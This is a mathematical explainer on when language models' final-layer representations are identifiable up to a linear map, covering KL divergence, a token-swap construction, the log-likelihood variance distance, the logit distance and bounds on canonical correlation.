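The offset lets the final states themselves span all m dimensions only if c is nonzero, which means the hyperplane misses the origin. For example, the width could be 4, with all weights equal to 1 and an offset of (1, 0, 0, 0).

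| Context | After centring and rescaling | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (2, 1, −1, −1) |
| 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (2, −1, 1, −1) |
| 3 | (1, −1, −1, 1) | (2, −1, −1, 1) |
| 4 | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | (0, −1, 1, 1) |

The entries of each final state sum to 1, so the entries of the difference between any two sum to 0, and the differences span only three dimensions. But the final states for contexts 1 and 4 add up to (2, 0, 0, 0), which is twice the offset. The final states therefore span the offset as well as the three-dimensional space of centred vectors, which makes four dimensions. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) notes that an offset can add at most one dimension, but one is enough here. GPT-2 can therefore meet the version of the condition that uses the states themselves, which Marconato and colleagues adopted before Nielsen and colleagues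 did in 2026.

If c is zero, for example because the model has no offset, the newer condition fails too. The final states then span m − 1 dimensions, but if the unembedding differences span all m, U is the entire span of the final states. By extended linear equivalence, identical predictions from two such models still determine the complete final states up to an invertible linear map. Only the unembedding vectors have a component that the predictions don't determine, along the direction with entries 1/γⱼ.

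A model that combines a final LayerNorm with an output bias, as GPT-J does, always has this kind of redundancy. With the constant 1 appended to carry the bias, the final states satisfy Σ fⱼ(x)/γⱼ − c·1 = 0, so they span at most m of their m + 1 dimensions for any value of c. Adding t/γⱼ to each entry j of a token's unembedding vector and subtracting tc from its bias therefore leaves every logit unchanged. Again, this change does not affect the final states. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* avoids the problem by removing the redundant direction from LayerNorm models before analysing the output layer.

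Llama and many other recent models use RMS normalisation, which does not subtract the average, so nothing in the architecture forces their final states onto a hyperplane. But *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) found that hidden vectors in such models are nearly perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1). A nearly unused direction does not violate the diversity condition, which requires only that the vectors span the space, however little they extend in any direction.

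### When a model feeds its own states back in

In ordinary text generation, a GPT-style model uses the final state only to predict the next token. Later positions draw on vectors from earlier layers, so any directions of the final state that the output layer ignores have no further effect. In some newer designs, these directions can influence later computation. Models with "continuous thoughts" feed a hidden state back in as the next input vector instead of choosing a token, and recurrent-depth models apply the same block of layers to a hidden state many times.

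*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) proves that errors can still build up in these directions when next-token prediction is perfect. In the proof, a hidden state has a part T, which contains everything needed to predict the next token, and a part s, which the output layer ignores. Each time the model reads a token, s takes a random step that can't be predicted from the earlier text and has mean squared size ρ.

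Suppose a learned map advances the hidden state without reading any tokens. Its best prediction for the next value of s is the current value. The mean squared error in s is ρ after one application and Hρ after H applications, because s has taken H independent steps that the map could not predict. The model's next-token predictions on ordinary text are still optimal, so the training loss does not reveal this error.

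The error grows without limit because s keeps the full effect of every step. Hong also considers a state that keeps 90% of its value at each step. With a one-step error of 1, the error is about 4.29 after 8 steps and 5.08 after 16, and it never exceeds about 5.26. For the random walk, the error would be 8 after 8 steps and 16 after 16.

The proof concerns an artificial process in which drift does not affect the text, because Hong's map updates T without using s. In a real network, the layers that receive the state could use every coordinate. Models 1 and 2 illustrate the possible effect. Their final states for context 3 are (1, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 4), and both models give "mat" and "sofa" equal probability. If another layer added the third coordinate to the first, the first two coordinates would become (3, 1) in Model 1 and (5, 1) in Model 2. "Mat" would then be about 7 times as likely as "sofa"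 in Model 1 and about 55 times as likely in Model 2.

Showing that two models of this kind behave alike therefore requires comparing their predictions both on ordinary text and after they have fed their states back in. Even an invertible change of coordinates, which is harmless in an ordinary model if the unembedding vectors compensate for it, also requires a matching change in the layers that read the state. Hong recommends measuring the error after several steps directly, since a low next-token loss does not limit it.

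## Why a small KL divergence can hide different representations

Two language models can make nearly equal predictions even when their last layers are not close to a linear match, which limits the usefulness of the linear identifiability theorem. Theorem 3.1 in the 2025 paper by Nielsen and colleagues shows this for any width m of at least 2 and any vocabulary of at least m + 1 tokens. For every positive number ε, there are two such models whose KL divergence is at most ε but whose final states are not related by any invertible linear map. The mismatch does not fade as ε shrinks, because the final states of both models can stay fixed while the KL divergence goes to zero.

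### Swapping two tokens

This can happen even with two models of width 2 that have four tokens and four equally likely contexts. Each context has one token that clearly fits. The second model is a copy of the first, except that the vectors for "seven" and "blue" are swapped, and so are the final states of the contexts they fit.

| Context | Fitting token | Final state, original | Final state, swapped |
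|---|---|---|---|
| 1. He poured a cup of | tea | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2. The capital of France is | Paris | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3. Three plus four is | seven | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| 4. The colour of a clear sky is | blue | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

In both models, each token's unembedding vector points the same way as the final state in its row but has length ρ. The vector for "seven" is therefore (−ρ, 0) in the original model and (0, −ρ) in the swapped one.

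In context 1, the logits of "tea", "Paris", "seven" and "blue" are ρ, 0, −ρ and 0 in the original model and ρ, 0, 0 and −ρ in the swapped one. The softmax total, e^ρ + 2 + e^−ρ, is the same in both, so the models agree exactly about "tea" and "Paris". They disagree only about "seven" and "blue", whose log-probabilities differ by ρ in opposite directions. The KL divergence in this context is ρ times the original model's probability for "blue" minus ρ times its probability for "seven", or

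ρ(1 − e^−ρ) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^−ρ).

The other three contexts give the same value, so this is also the average. It is 0.129 when ρ is 3, 0.0148 when ρ is 6 and 0.00007 when ρ is 12. Reversing the KL divergence gives the same numbers, so a symmetric version would not help.

The final states do not depend on ρ. They match the states of Models C and A from the earlier example of mean canonical correlation, up to a change of coordinates: replacing each state's two coordinates with their sum and difference turns the original model's states into Model C's and the swapped model's into Model A's. As in that example, no matrix relates the two sets of states, and the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so their mean is 0.5 for every ρ.

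A linear probe can therefore work on one of these models even if no equivalent probe works on the other, however small the KL divergence between them. The example is still possible with final normalisation, because every final state in both models has length 1.

### The general construction

The proof by Nielsen and colleagues uses the same idea for any width. It starts from a model whose unembedding vectors all have length ρ. Each final state makes an acute angle with the vector of one token, its top token, and a larger angle with every other token's vector. To construct the second model, the proof permutes the unembedding vectors among the tokens, then moves each final state so that its length and its angle to its top token's vector stay the same.

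As ρ grows, the top token's lead over every other token grows in proportion, so its probability approaches 1 in both models. For any other token, the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities grows at most in proportion to ρ, while the probability that multiplies it in the KL divergence shrinks exponentially. Every term in the sum therefore goes to zero.

With m + 2 or more tokens, the proof swaps two tokens that, like "seven" and "blue", point along −e₁ and −e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the first two coordinate directions. With only m + 1 tokens, moving one token from −e₁ to −e₂ is enough.

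If the model has many more contexts, there may be no continuous function, linear or not, that maps the first model's final states to the second's. The proof places two sequences of contexts on either side of the border between two tokens' regions, so that their final states approach the same point in the first model. In the second model, one sequence's states are unchanged and the other's are rotated by 90 degrees. A function from the first model's states to the second's would have to send points that are arbitrarily close together to points that stay apart, so it can't be continuous.

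The formal statement shows only that no exact linear map exists. To see how large the mismatch can be, Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of two-dimensional models. They spaced the unembedding vectors evenly around a circle and sampled final states that were closest in angle to their own token's vector. They permuted the tokens and their final states to make the second model. The table compares their results with the four-token example.

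| ρ | KL, four tokens | Correlation, four tokens | KL, simulated models | Correlation, simulated models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.129 | 0.5 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.0148 | 0.5 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0011 | 0.5 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.00007 | 0.5 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.000005 | 0.5 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0000003 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The simulated models' KL divergence falls by almost four orders of magnitude, and their final states remain almost completely uncorrelated throughout.

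None of this contradicts the identifiability theorem, because the two models' predictions differ at every finite ρ. When ρ is 12, for example, the swapped model makes "seven" about 160,000 times as likely after "He poured a cup of" as the original model does. In the limit, each model would put all its probability on one token, and the log-ratios that the identifiability proof uses to recover the final states would be infinite. No model in the family makes such predictions, so there is no limiting pair of models to which the theorem could apply.

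### Why improbable tokens barely count

Suppose a second model's logits in some context are the first model's plus a change h(y) for each token. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives an exact formula,

KL = log E[e^h] − E[h],

where E is the average over tokens weighted by the first model's probabilities. For small changes, this is approximately half the variance of h under the same weights. The variance appears, rather than the average square, because adding one constant to all the logits does not affect the predictions.

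The weights matter. In the toy model from the start, "sofa" has a probability of 0.268 and "moon" has a probability of 0.005. Raising the logit of "sofa" by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of about 0.001. Raising the logit of "moon" by the same amount produces about a fortieth of that, 0.000025.

Lowering the logit of a token with a small probability p by a large amount t produces a KL divergence of roughly p(t − 1), so the logit of an already improbable token can fall very far while the divergence stays small. Raising its logit also produces little divergence until the token becomes probable. In the four-token example, the logits of "seven" and "blue" change by ρ in context 1, but the larger of their two probabilities is only about e^−ρ. As ρ grows, the KL divergence therefore shrinks, while the logit distance grows because it gives all tokens equal weight.

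The same approximation shows how closely a prediction determines a final state. If the unembedding vectors stay the same and the final state moves by a vector Δ, the KL divergence is about half the variance of Δ·g(y) over the tokens, again weighted by their probabilities. Suppose ten tokens share nearly all the probability. Their unembedding vectors differ in at most nine independent directions. The largest GPT-2 has a width of 1,600, so the final state could move slightly in at least 1,591 independent directions without changing the relative logits of those ten tokens. Such a move would affect the KL divergence only through the improbable tokens. There are about 50,000 of them, so they could have some effect together, but their total probability is small by assumption.

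If two models' next-token distributions are exactly equal, their log-ratios match for every pair of tokens, however improbable. The identifiability proof uses m independent log-ratios, which can come from any tokens in the vocabulary. But when few tokens are plausible, a small KL divergence constrains most of these log-ratios only very loosely. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to this weakness and so study models with a probability floor, which stops any token from becoming arbitrarily improbable.

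### Why rare contexts barely count

KL divergence is also an average over contexts. If two models agree everywhere except in one context in a million, where their KL divergence is 5, the average is 0.000005. The models would look almost identical on ordinary text.

In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) give an example based on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A prompt might pair "Gandhi was" with "Indian" and "Jefferson was" with "American", then give another name and leave the model to complete the pattern. The proof starts from a simplified model of text, a mixture of hidden Markov models. Earlier work had shown that the best predictor for this kind of text learns in context once the prompt contains enough examples.

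The altered model gives the same probabilities as this predictor until it reaches the answer at the end of a prompt with n examples. There it gives the two most likely answers almost equal probabilities, with the original runner-up slightly ahead, so its top answer is wrong. The KL divergence on each such prompt is at most about log 2, or 0.7, so the total KL divergence is at most about 0.7 times the probability that ordinary text takes the form of such a prompt. That probability shrinks exponentially as n grows. So for any ε, if n is large enough, the altered model's KL divergence from the original is below ε, yet it gets the answer wrong every time. The altered model is different for each n, so the proof does not produce one fixed model that fails at prompts of every length.

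KL divergence ignores contexts of probability zero. Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They then gave the models prompts that broke this pattern, such as one with an "a" after a "b", and checked whether the completed strings still had equal numbers of both letters. After ordinary training, they did 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 runs. Two other versions, one given extra training on helpful completions of broken prompts and the other on misleading ones, reached the same test loss but had very different success rates. Since the loss cannot explain the 43.7%, the researchers attribute it to the inductive biases of the model and its training, meaning their tendency to find some solutions rather than others.

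These results concern behaviour. For representations, rare contexts matter less than improbable tokens, at least when the measure is mean canonical correlation. That score averages over the same contexts as the KL divergence, so a few unusual final states normally have little effect on it. The swap in the four-token example lowers the score because it affects half of all contexts. But a linear map that fits two models well on ordinary text may still fail on the unusual prompts that a safety researcher wants to study.

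### What a small KL divergence does guarantee

A small KL divergence does limit how well anyone can tell two models' samples apart. The limit comes from Pinsker's inequality, which concerns the total variation distance between two distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality states that

total variation ≤ √(KL / 2).

Suppose a coin toss selects one of the two four-token models, and an observer sees a random context and one token sampled from the selected model. The observer's best guess about which model was selected is right with probability ½ plus half the total variation. When ρ is 12, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation to 0.006, so the guess is right at most 50.3% of the time. The actual total variation is much smaller, about 0.000006, because the models differ only in how often they produce two tokens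 that almost never appear.

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, apply the inequality to longer passages. Both models continue openings taken from the first model's text, and a yes-or-no test reads each opening and the k tokens that follow, for example to check that a calculation is correct. If the KL divergence averages κ per token, the two models' pass rates differ by at most √(kκ/2). With κ at 0.00007 and continuations of 100 tokens, that is about 6 percentage points. The bound holds for any such test, however much computing power it takes.

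This explains why two models can seem interchangeable to their users while their last layers differ. But the guarantee covers only samples generated in contexts drawn from the first model's usual distribution. Someone who chooses the prompts can test the rare contexts where the models disagree. With access to log-probabilities, they can distinguish the four-token models in a single query when ρ is 12, because the log-probability of "seven" in context 1 is about −24 in one model and −12 in the other.

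### Low training loss and natural text

Suppose a training dataset assigns exactly one correct label to each input. Nielsen and colleagues conclude in their Corollary 3.2 that two models can then both have a cross-entropy loss as close to zero as we like, even though no linear map relates their final states. They use the same construction as before, with each input's correct label as its top token.

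In the four-token example, both models have a loss of 2 log(1 + e^−ρ), so training would not favor one over the other. Longer vectors give a larger ρ and always lower the loss here, so training would favor them. The loss is 0.097 when ρ is 3, 0.005 when ρ is 6 and 0.000012 when ρ is 12.

Natural text violates the assumption of one correct label. After "He poured a cup of", the next word could be "tea" or "coffee", and no model can know which. A model's expected loss equals its KL divergence from the true distribution plus the entropy of that distribution, which measures the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. With one label per input, the entropy is zero and the loss can approach zero. With natural text, the loss can at best approach the entropy. (Most long contexts in a training corpus do occur only once, so the assumption nearly holds for the corpus itself. But a model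 could exploit this only by memorising the text.)

The linear match can fail even when the next token is uncertain. We can replace each of the four tokens with a pair of alternatives, such as "tea" and "coffee", and add a third dimension that only affects the relative probability of the two tokens in a pair. Each of the four contexts now has two versions, with third coordinates of 1 and −1. The unembedding vectors of each pair have third coordinates of 0.55 and −0.55, so one alternative is always three times as likely as the other. Both models have this third dimension, and one of them still swaps the "seven" pair with the "blue" pair.

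The loss can now never fall below 0.56, the entropy of a three-to-one choice. The KL divergence between the models is unchanged, because they split the probability within each pair the same way, and it still goes to zero as ρ grows. Two of the three canonical correlations are 1 and the third is 0, so their mean is 0.67 for every ρ. Both models' losses approach the best possible value, even though their final states do not match.

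The swapped model cannot closely match the original when tokens from different pairs compete. We can add to the example with four single tokens the context "The train arrives in", which could continue with "Paris" or with "seven", as in "seven minutes". In the original model, the vectors for these tokens are at right angles, and a final state halfway between them makes the two about equally likely. In the swapped model, the vectors point in opposite directions, so any final state that raises the logit of "Paris" lowers that of "seven" by the same amount. The swapped model's best final state is (0, 0), which gives all four tokens a probability of ¼. When ρ is large, the KL divergence in this context is therefore at least about log 2, or 0.69. If one context in a hundred were like this, it would add 0.007 to the average, more than ninety times the 0.00007 that the original contexts produce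 when ρ is 12.

The same issue affects the general proof when contexts lie close to the border between two tokens' regions. There, the second most likely token has a substantial probability, and the permutation may change its logit by an amount proportional to ρ. The KL divergence for any single context still goes to zero as ρ grows. But if the final states filled the space evenly right up to the border, the share of contexts close enough to matter would shrink like 1/ρ while the KL divergence in each grew like ρ, so the average would not go to zero. The published proof goes from single contexts to the average without ruling out this case. The theorem still holds because the case cannot arise with a finite set of contexts, such as the one in the four-token example.

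In natural text, several tokens compete in many contexts, which limits which tokens a model could rearrange without raising its loss much. "Tea" competes with "coffee" and "water", and probably with hundreds of other words in one context or another. A model that placed these words badly relative to one another would have a higher loss. The model has more freedom in placing tokens that rarely compete, and in the many directions of a final state that affect only improbable tokens. Nielsen and colleagues point out that language models often face contexts with only a few plausible next tokens. The theorem's mechanism could therefore operate in real language models, but a permutation as clean as the one in the proof would probably raise the loss considerably on real text. How much freedom remains is an empirical question, because the theorem shows only that mismatched models exist, not that training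 finds them.

### Retrained image classifiers

Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same kind of rearrangement in trained networks. They trained the same classifier ten times, from different random starting points, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier computed its final states with a ResNet18, a standard image network, whose output the researchers limited to two numbers so that they could plot the states directly.

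In the plots, images of each class form a cluster, and the clusters fan out in different directions. Automobiles were next to trucks and cats were next to dogs in all ten models, but other neighbours changed from run to run. Aeroplanes were next to birds in five models, while in four others frogs lay between them. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one model and between automobiles and horses in another. These two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation between their final states was 0.55.

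The researchers suggest that separating very similar classes would hurt performance, while the network can place other classes in several equally good ways. This fits the role of competition in the four-token example. A photograph of a truck can look like one of a car, so the classifier must give both labels substantial probability, but it rarely needs to do so for a truck and a horse.

However, the experiment is not an example of a small KL divergence between models with different representations. The KL divergence between the two models was 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other, higher than in any row of the simulated results. The models had similar losses but made different predictions. Their losses were also well above the near-zero losses in Corollary 3.2. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes would give a loss of 2.30, and the models were only about halfway from there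 to perfect prediction. The experiment is good evidence that retraining can rearrange classes without changing the loss much, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's.

The two-dimensional last layer also makes such rearrangements more likely. Clusters that fan out around a point in a plane can each have only two immediate neighbours, so with ten classes most pairs must be apart, and there are many possible arrangements. In a last layer with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, a class or token can be close to many others at once, which makes such arbitrary choices less necessary.

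## The log-likelihood variance distance

Two models can have mismatched final states even when the KL divergence between their predictions is small, because KL divergence gives improbable tokens so little weight. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) therefore defined the log-likelihood variance (LLV) distance between predictions, which counts improbable tokens as much as probable ones. They proved that when this distance is small enough, the two models' last layers must be close to a linear match. It was the first distance shown to have this property.

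### Writing one final state in terms of the other

The proof of the identifiability theorem recovers a final state from the log-ratios of m tokens' probabilities to the pivot's. If two models' predictions differ, these log-ratios differ too, and the same algebra shows how the difference affects the final states. *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* (Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi, 2024) described the departure from a linear match in terms of log-likelihoods. The 2025 version also puts both models' log-ratios on a common scale.

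Let r(y, x) be the log-ratio between the probabilities of token y and the pivot in context x, and let s(y) be its standard deviation over contexts. With primes for the second model, the error for token y is

δ(y, x) = r(y, x)/s(y) − r′(y, x)/s′(y).

Let L and L′ again hold the two models' unembedding differences for m tokens, and let S and S′ be diagonal matrices with entries 1/s(y) and 1/s′(y). The m errors then form the vector δ(x) = S Lᵀ f(x) − S′ L′ᵀ f′(x). If both models meet the diversity condition, solving for f(x) gives

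f(x) = Ã f′(x) + h(x), with Ã = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ S⁻¹ S′ L′ᵀ and h(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ S⁻¹ δ(x).

So the first model's final state is an invertible linear map of the second's plus an error term. The error term depends on the context only through a difference of log-probabilities. If the two models' predictions are equal, the error vanishes and Ã becomes the matrix A of the identifiability theorem. A similar formula relates the unembedding vectors.

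The error does no harm if it is the same in every context. Suppose the ratio of the probability of "mat" to that of "moon" is always twice as large in the second model as in the first. The predictions differ in every context, but the log-ratio always shifts by log 2, so its standard deviation stays the same and h(x) is a fixed vector. The final states are then the same up to a linear map and a constant shift. A linear probe can correct for the shift with its constant term, and the shift doesn't change canonical correlation.

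The relevant quantity is therefore how much δ(y, x) varies over contexts. Because both log-ratios have a standard deviation of 1 after scaling, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − c), where c is their correlation. In the four-token example, with "tea" as the pivot, the log-ratios for "Paris" are as follows.

| Context | Original model | Swapped model | Error after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
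| 1. He poured a cup of | −ρ | −ρ | 0 |
| 2. The capital of France is | ρ | ρ | 0 |
| 3. Three plus four is | ρ | −ρ | 2 |
| 4. The colour of a clear sky is | −ρ | ρ | −2 |

Both columns of log-ratios have standard deviation ρ, so dividing each column by its standard deviation removes ρ. Their correlation is 0 and the variance of the error is 2, however small the KL divergence becomes.

### The four terms of the distance

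The LLV distance is the largest of four terms. The first compares the models token by token. For each token y, it takes the standard deviation over contexts of

log p(y | x)/s(y) − log p′(y | x)/s′(y),

then does the same with the pivot's log-probabilities in place of y's, still divided by s(y) and s′(y). The term t₁ is the largest value that any token produces. Since δ(y, x) is the difference between these two quantities, its standard deviation is at most 2t₁.

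The second term, t₂, swaps the roles of tokens and contexts. It uses a pivot context x₀ and a chosen set of other contexts. The scale s(x) of a context is the standard deviation of log p(y | x) − log p(y | x₀) over the vocabulary, counting every token equally. For each chosen context, t₂ measures how much the difference between the two models' scaled log-probabilities varies from token to token. It controls the error for the unembedding vectors, just as t₁ does for the final states.

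The remaining terms compare the scales themselves. The largest difference between s(y) and s′(y) is t₃, and the largest difference between s(x) and s′(x) is t₄. The distance is

d_LLV(p, p′) = max{ t₁, t₂, λt₃, λt₄ },

where λ is a small positive number that the user chooses. Nielsen and colleagues set it to 0.00001.

Only t₁ and t₂ matter for the bound on representations. The other two terms make the distance a true metric, which must be zero only when the predictions are equal. For instance, two copies of the original four-token model, one with ρ = 3 and the other with ρ = 6, give the fitting token probabilities of 0.907 and 0.995, so their predictions differ. But their final states are the same and their log-probabilities differ only in scale, so t₁ and t₂ are zero. The scales for "seven" are 4.24 and 8.49, so λt₃ is about 0.00004 and the distance is just above zero.

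Between the original and swapped models, t₁ and t₂ are both 0.71, so the LLV distance is 0.71 for every ρ from 3 to 18 and does not shrink as the KL divergence does. Nielsen and colleagues report that the LLV distance stays near 1.32 for their simulated pairs of two-dimensional models.

### Why all tokens but one must count

The distance is a metric only if it covers every token but one, counting the pivot as covered. If it left out both "coffee" and "water", then in a context outside the set chosen for t₂, two models could assign the same probability to every other token but divide the rest differently between these two, and the distance could still be zero. If only "coffee" is left out, the other tokens' probabilities determine its probability, because they must all sum to one.

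The definition divides by the scales, so they must also be nonzero. This rules out models that give the same predictions in every context and models in which some covered token is always exactly as likely as the pivot.

Nielsen and colleagues list the need for nearly all tokens as a limitation, and this requirement is demanding for a language model. The distance for GPT-2 would cover 50,256 tokens, and because t₁ is a maximum, one badly matched token would be enough to make the distance large, even if that token were a fragment of a word that almost never occurs. The bound on the final states uses only the pivot and m other tokens (1,601 in total for the largest GPT-2), so the remaining tokens can raise the distance without strengthening the bound.

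The value also depends on arbitrary choices. In the four-token example, leaving out "blue" and context 4 gives 0.71, while leaving out "Paris" and context 2 gives 0.63. The logit distance, which the same group studied in 2026, needs no pivot, left-out token or scales.

### A similarity score from singular vectors

To state their theorem, Nielsen and colleagues needed a score for how close two models are to linear equivalence. They based it on PLS-SVD, a form of partial least squares, which finds pairs of directions along which two sets of vectors vary together. It selects the pairs with the highest covariance, so it gives more weight than canonical correlation does to directions in which the vectors vary a lot.

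The score compares Lᵀf(x) and L′ᵀf′(x), the two models' vectors of m log-ratios, with each entry scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Changing the coordinates of the last layer does not affect these vectors if the unembedding vectors change to compensate. Their cross-covariance matrix contains the covariance of every entry of one vector with every entry of the other. Its singular vectors give the pairs of directions, and its singular values give the covariance along each pair. The similarity is the average of the m singular values. It never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 for models with equal predictions.

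A second score does the same for the unembedding vectors, using m contexts instead of m tokens. The dissimilarity of the two models is 1 minus the lower score. This dissimilarity is 0.65 for the original and swapped models, since the singular values are 0.71 and 0 for both the final states and the unembedding vectors.

This score can be high even when canonical correlation is low. For example, a model of width 2 might have two scaled log-ratios with a correlation of 0.98. Nearly all their variation then lies along one direction, which has a variance of 1.98, while the perpendicular direction has a variance of only 0.02. If a second model agrees perfectly along the first direction and is unrelated along the other, the singular values are 1.98 and 0, so the similarity is 0.99. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so their mean is 0.5. However, a score based on covariance is much less affected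 by the noisy directions that Roeder and colleagues warned about.

### The bound and when it is informative

If the LLV distance between two models is at most ε, their dissimilarity is at most 2mε (Theorem 4.6 in the preprint, 4.7 in the published version).

The proof compares the covariance matrix of the first model's scaled log-ratios with the cross-covariance matrix between the two models. The covariance matrix has 1s on its diagonal, so its singular values add up to m and their average is 1. Corresponding entries of the two matrices differ by at most 2ε, because the scaled log-ratios have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of at most 2ε. The difference between the matrices can therefore stretch a vector by a factor of at most 2mε. By Weyl's inequality, corresponding singular values of the two matrices differ by at most that amount, so the average for the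 cross-covariance matrix is at least 1 − 2mε. The argument for the unembedding vectors is the same, with t₂ in place of t₁.

Dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, so the theorem is informative only if ε is below 1/(2m). This threshold is 0.25 for a model of width 2 but about 0.00065 for the smallest GPT-2, which has width 768. At that distance, the two models' log-ratios would have a correlation above 0.999999 for every token that the distance covers. Separately trained language models are very unlikely to agree so closely.

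Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not tight. It gave no information about their own two-dimensional CIFAR-10 classifiers, which did not meet even the lenient threshold of 0.25.

Much of the looseness comes from the proof. The singular values of a matrix add up to at least the sum of its diagonal entries. The diagonal entries of the cross-covariance matrix are the correlations between the two models' log-ratios for the same token. Each error's variance is at most 4ε², so each correlation is at least 1 − 2ε², and so is the average singular value. The dissimilarity is therefore at most 2ε², whatever the width. With an LLV distance of 0.1 and a width of 768, the published bound is 154, which is useless, while this one is 0.02.

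The sharper bound is informative for any distance below 0.71, but it has the same weakness as the score, which can overlook directions in which the log-ratios hardly vary. In the example with singular values of 1.98 and 0, the dissimilarity is 0.01 even though one of the two directions has no match. A low dissimilarity also does not guarantee a small error in the final states themselves, because the lemma multiplies δ(x) by (Lᵀ)⁻¹, which can greatly enlarge it along directions in which the unembedding vectors differ little.

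### Wider networks on synthetic data

Nielsen and colleagues also tested whether training brings models close in this distance, which the theorem does not cover. They trained small networks to sort points in a plane into between 4 and 18 classes, using 16 to 256 units per hidden layer and twenty random starting points. Wider networks had smaller LLV distances between them on average, and the distances varied less from pair to pair. Their representations were also more similar.

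The researchers suggest that the inductive biases of larger models may favour similar representations, and Roeder and colleagues had reported a similar tendency for larger models and datasets. However, the LLV distance and the dissimilarity score are not independent evidence, because both are calculated from the same scaled log-probabilities and we would expect them to fall together. The informative result is that wider networks made more similar predictions by a measure that includes the improbable classes.

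"Width" in this experiment also refers to the hidden layers, not to m, the dimension of the last layer. With four classes, the diversity condition allows m to be at most three, so the threshold of 1/(2m) could not fall below about 0.17, however wide the hidden layers were. In a GPT-style model, the final state is as wide as the vectors in the layers before it. Increasing that width from 768 to 1,600 lowers the threshold from 0.00065 to 0.00031, so a larger language model would have to match its counterpart more closely before the published theorem applied to it.

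## The logit distance

In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues moved from the LLV distance to a simpler one, the straight-line distance between two models' centred logits. If u(x) is the list of the k centred logits that a model computes in context x, the logit distance d satisfies

d² = average over x of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²,

where ‖v‖² stands for the sum of the squared entries of v.

The toy model gives "mat", "sofa" and "moon" the probabilities 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005, and the second model from the KL divergence example gives them 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The table compares the two models' centred logits.

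| Token | Centred logit, toy model | Centred logit, second model | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2 | 1.71 | 0.08 |
| sofa | 1 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| moon | −3 | −2.54 | 0.21 |

The squared differences add up to 0.33, so the logit distance for this context is 0.57. "Moon" accounts for about two-thirds of the total, even though neither model gives it a probability above 1%.

### The same distance from log-ratios

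We can also compute the logit distance without centring. For each pair of tokens, we take the log-ratio of their probabilities in each model and square the difference between the two log-ratios. We then add up the squares and divide by k. In the toy example, the log-ratios differ by 0.12 for "mat" and "sofa", 0.75 for "mat" and "moon", and 0.63 for "sofa" and "moon". The squares add up to 0.98, and dividing by k = 3 gives 0.33, as before.

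Statisticians call the square root of this quantity the Aitchison distance, after John Aitchison, who developed methods for data made up of shares of a whole, such as the proportions of minerals in a rock. Nielsen and colleagues prove that, in every context, it equals the distance between the centred logits. The logit distance therefore depends only on the predictions, and anyone who has the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary can calculate it without the logits.

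The logit distance is also a metric. If it is zero, all the log-ratios agree, and because probabilities sum to one, the probabilities agree too (except perhaps in a set of contexts with probability zero). The distance is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality, so two models that are each within 1 of a third are within 2 of each other, which isn't guaranteed for KL divergence.

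### Equal weight for every token

Let h(y) again be the change in a token's logit from one model to the other. For small changes, the KL divergence in a context is about half the variance of h, with each token weighted by its probability. The squared logit distance is exactly k times the variance of h with all tokens weighted equally. In the toy model, raising the logit of either "sofa" or "moon" by 0.1 gives a squared logit distance of 0.0067, although the KL divergence for "moon" was only a fortieth of that for "sofa".

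This prevents the mismatched models from appearing close, as they did under the KL divergence, just because they disagreed only about very improbable tokens. The logit distance is the stricter measure. Its square is always at least twice the KL divergence, but bounding the logit distance from above using the KL divergence requires a lower bound on the token probabilities.

The logit distance is an average over contexts, as KL divergence is, so differences in rare contexts can still have little effect on it. A researcher who cares about unusual prompts has to measure the distance on a collection of such prompts.

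### A bound on mean canonical correlation

A small logit distance forces the two models' final states to be close to a linear match. How small it must be depends on how much the first model's logits vary from context to context. Their covariance matrix has k rows and k columns, but at most m of its eigenvalues are nonzero, because every logit is a weighted sum of the same m entries of the final state. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the logits along one direction. In decreasing order, call them μ₁ to μₘ. Nielsen and colleagues prove that

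mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (m·μₘ),

both for the final states and for the unembedding vectors.

The proof for the final states starts by treating the second model's logits as guesses of the first model's logits. These guesses are a linear function of the second model's final states, and their mean squared error is d². The best linear guess from those states therefore has a mean squared error of at most d².

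Canonical correlations show how good the best linear guess can be. Along a pair of directions with correlation c, the second model's states account for a share c² of the variance in the first model's states and miss the remaining 1 − c². The missed variance matters least if the worst matches fall in the directions where the logits vary least. Even in that case, with the correlations c₁ to cₘ in decreasing order, the error is

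(1 − c₁²)μ₁ + … + (1 − cₘ²)μₘ ≤ d².

Replacing every eigenvalue with the smallest one, μₘ, and using the fact that c² never exceeds c gives the bound.

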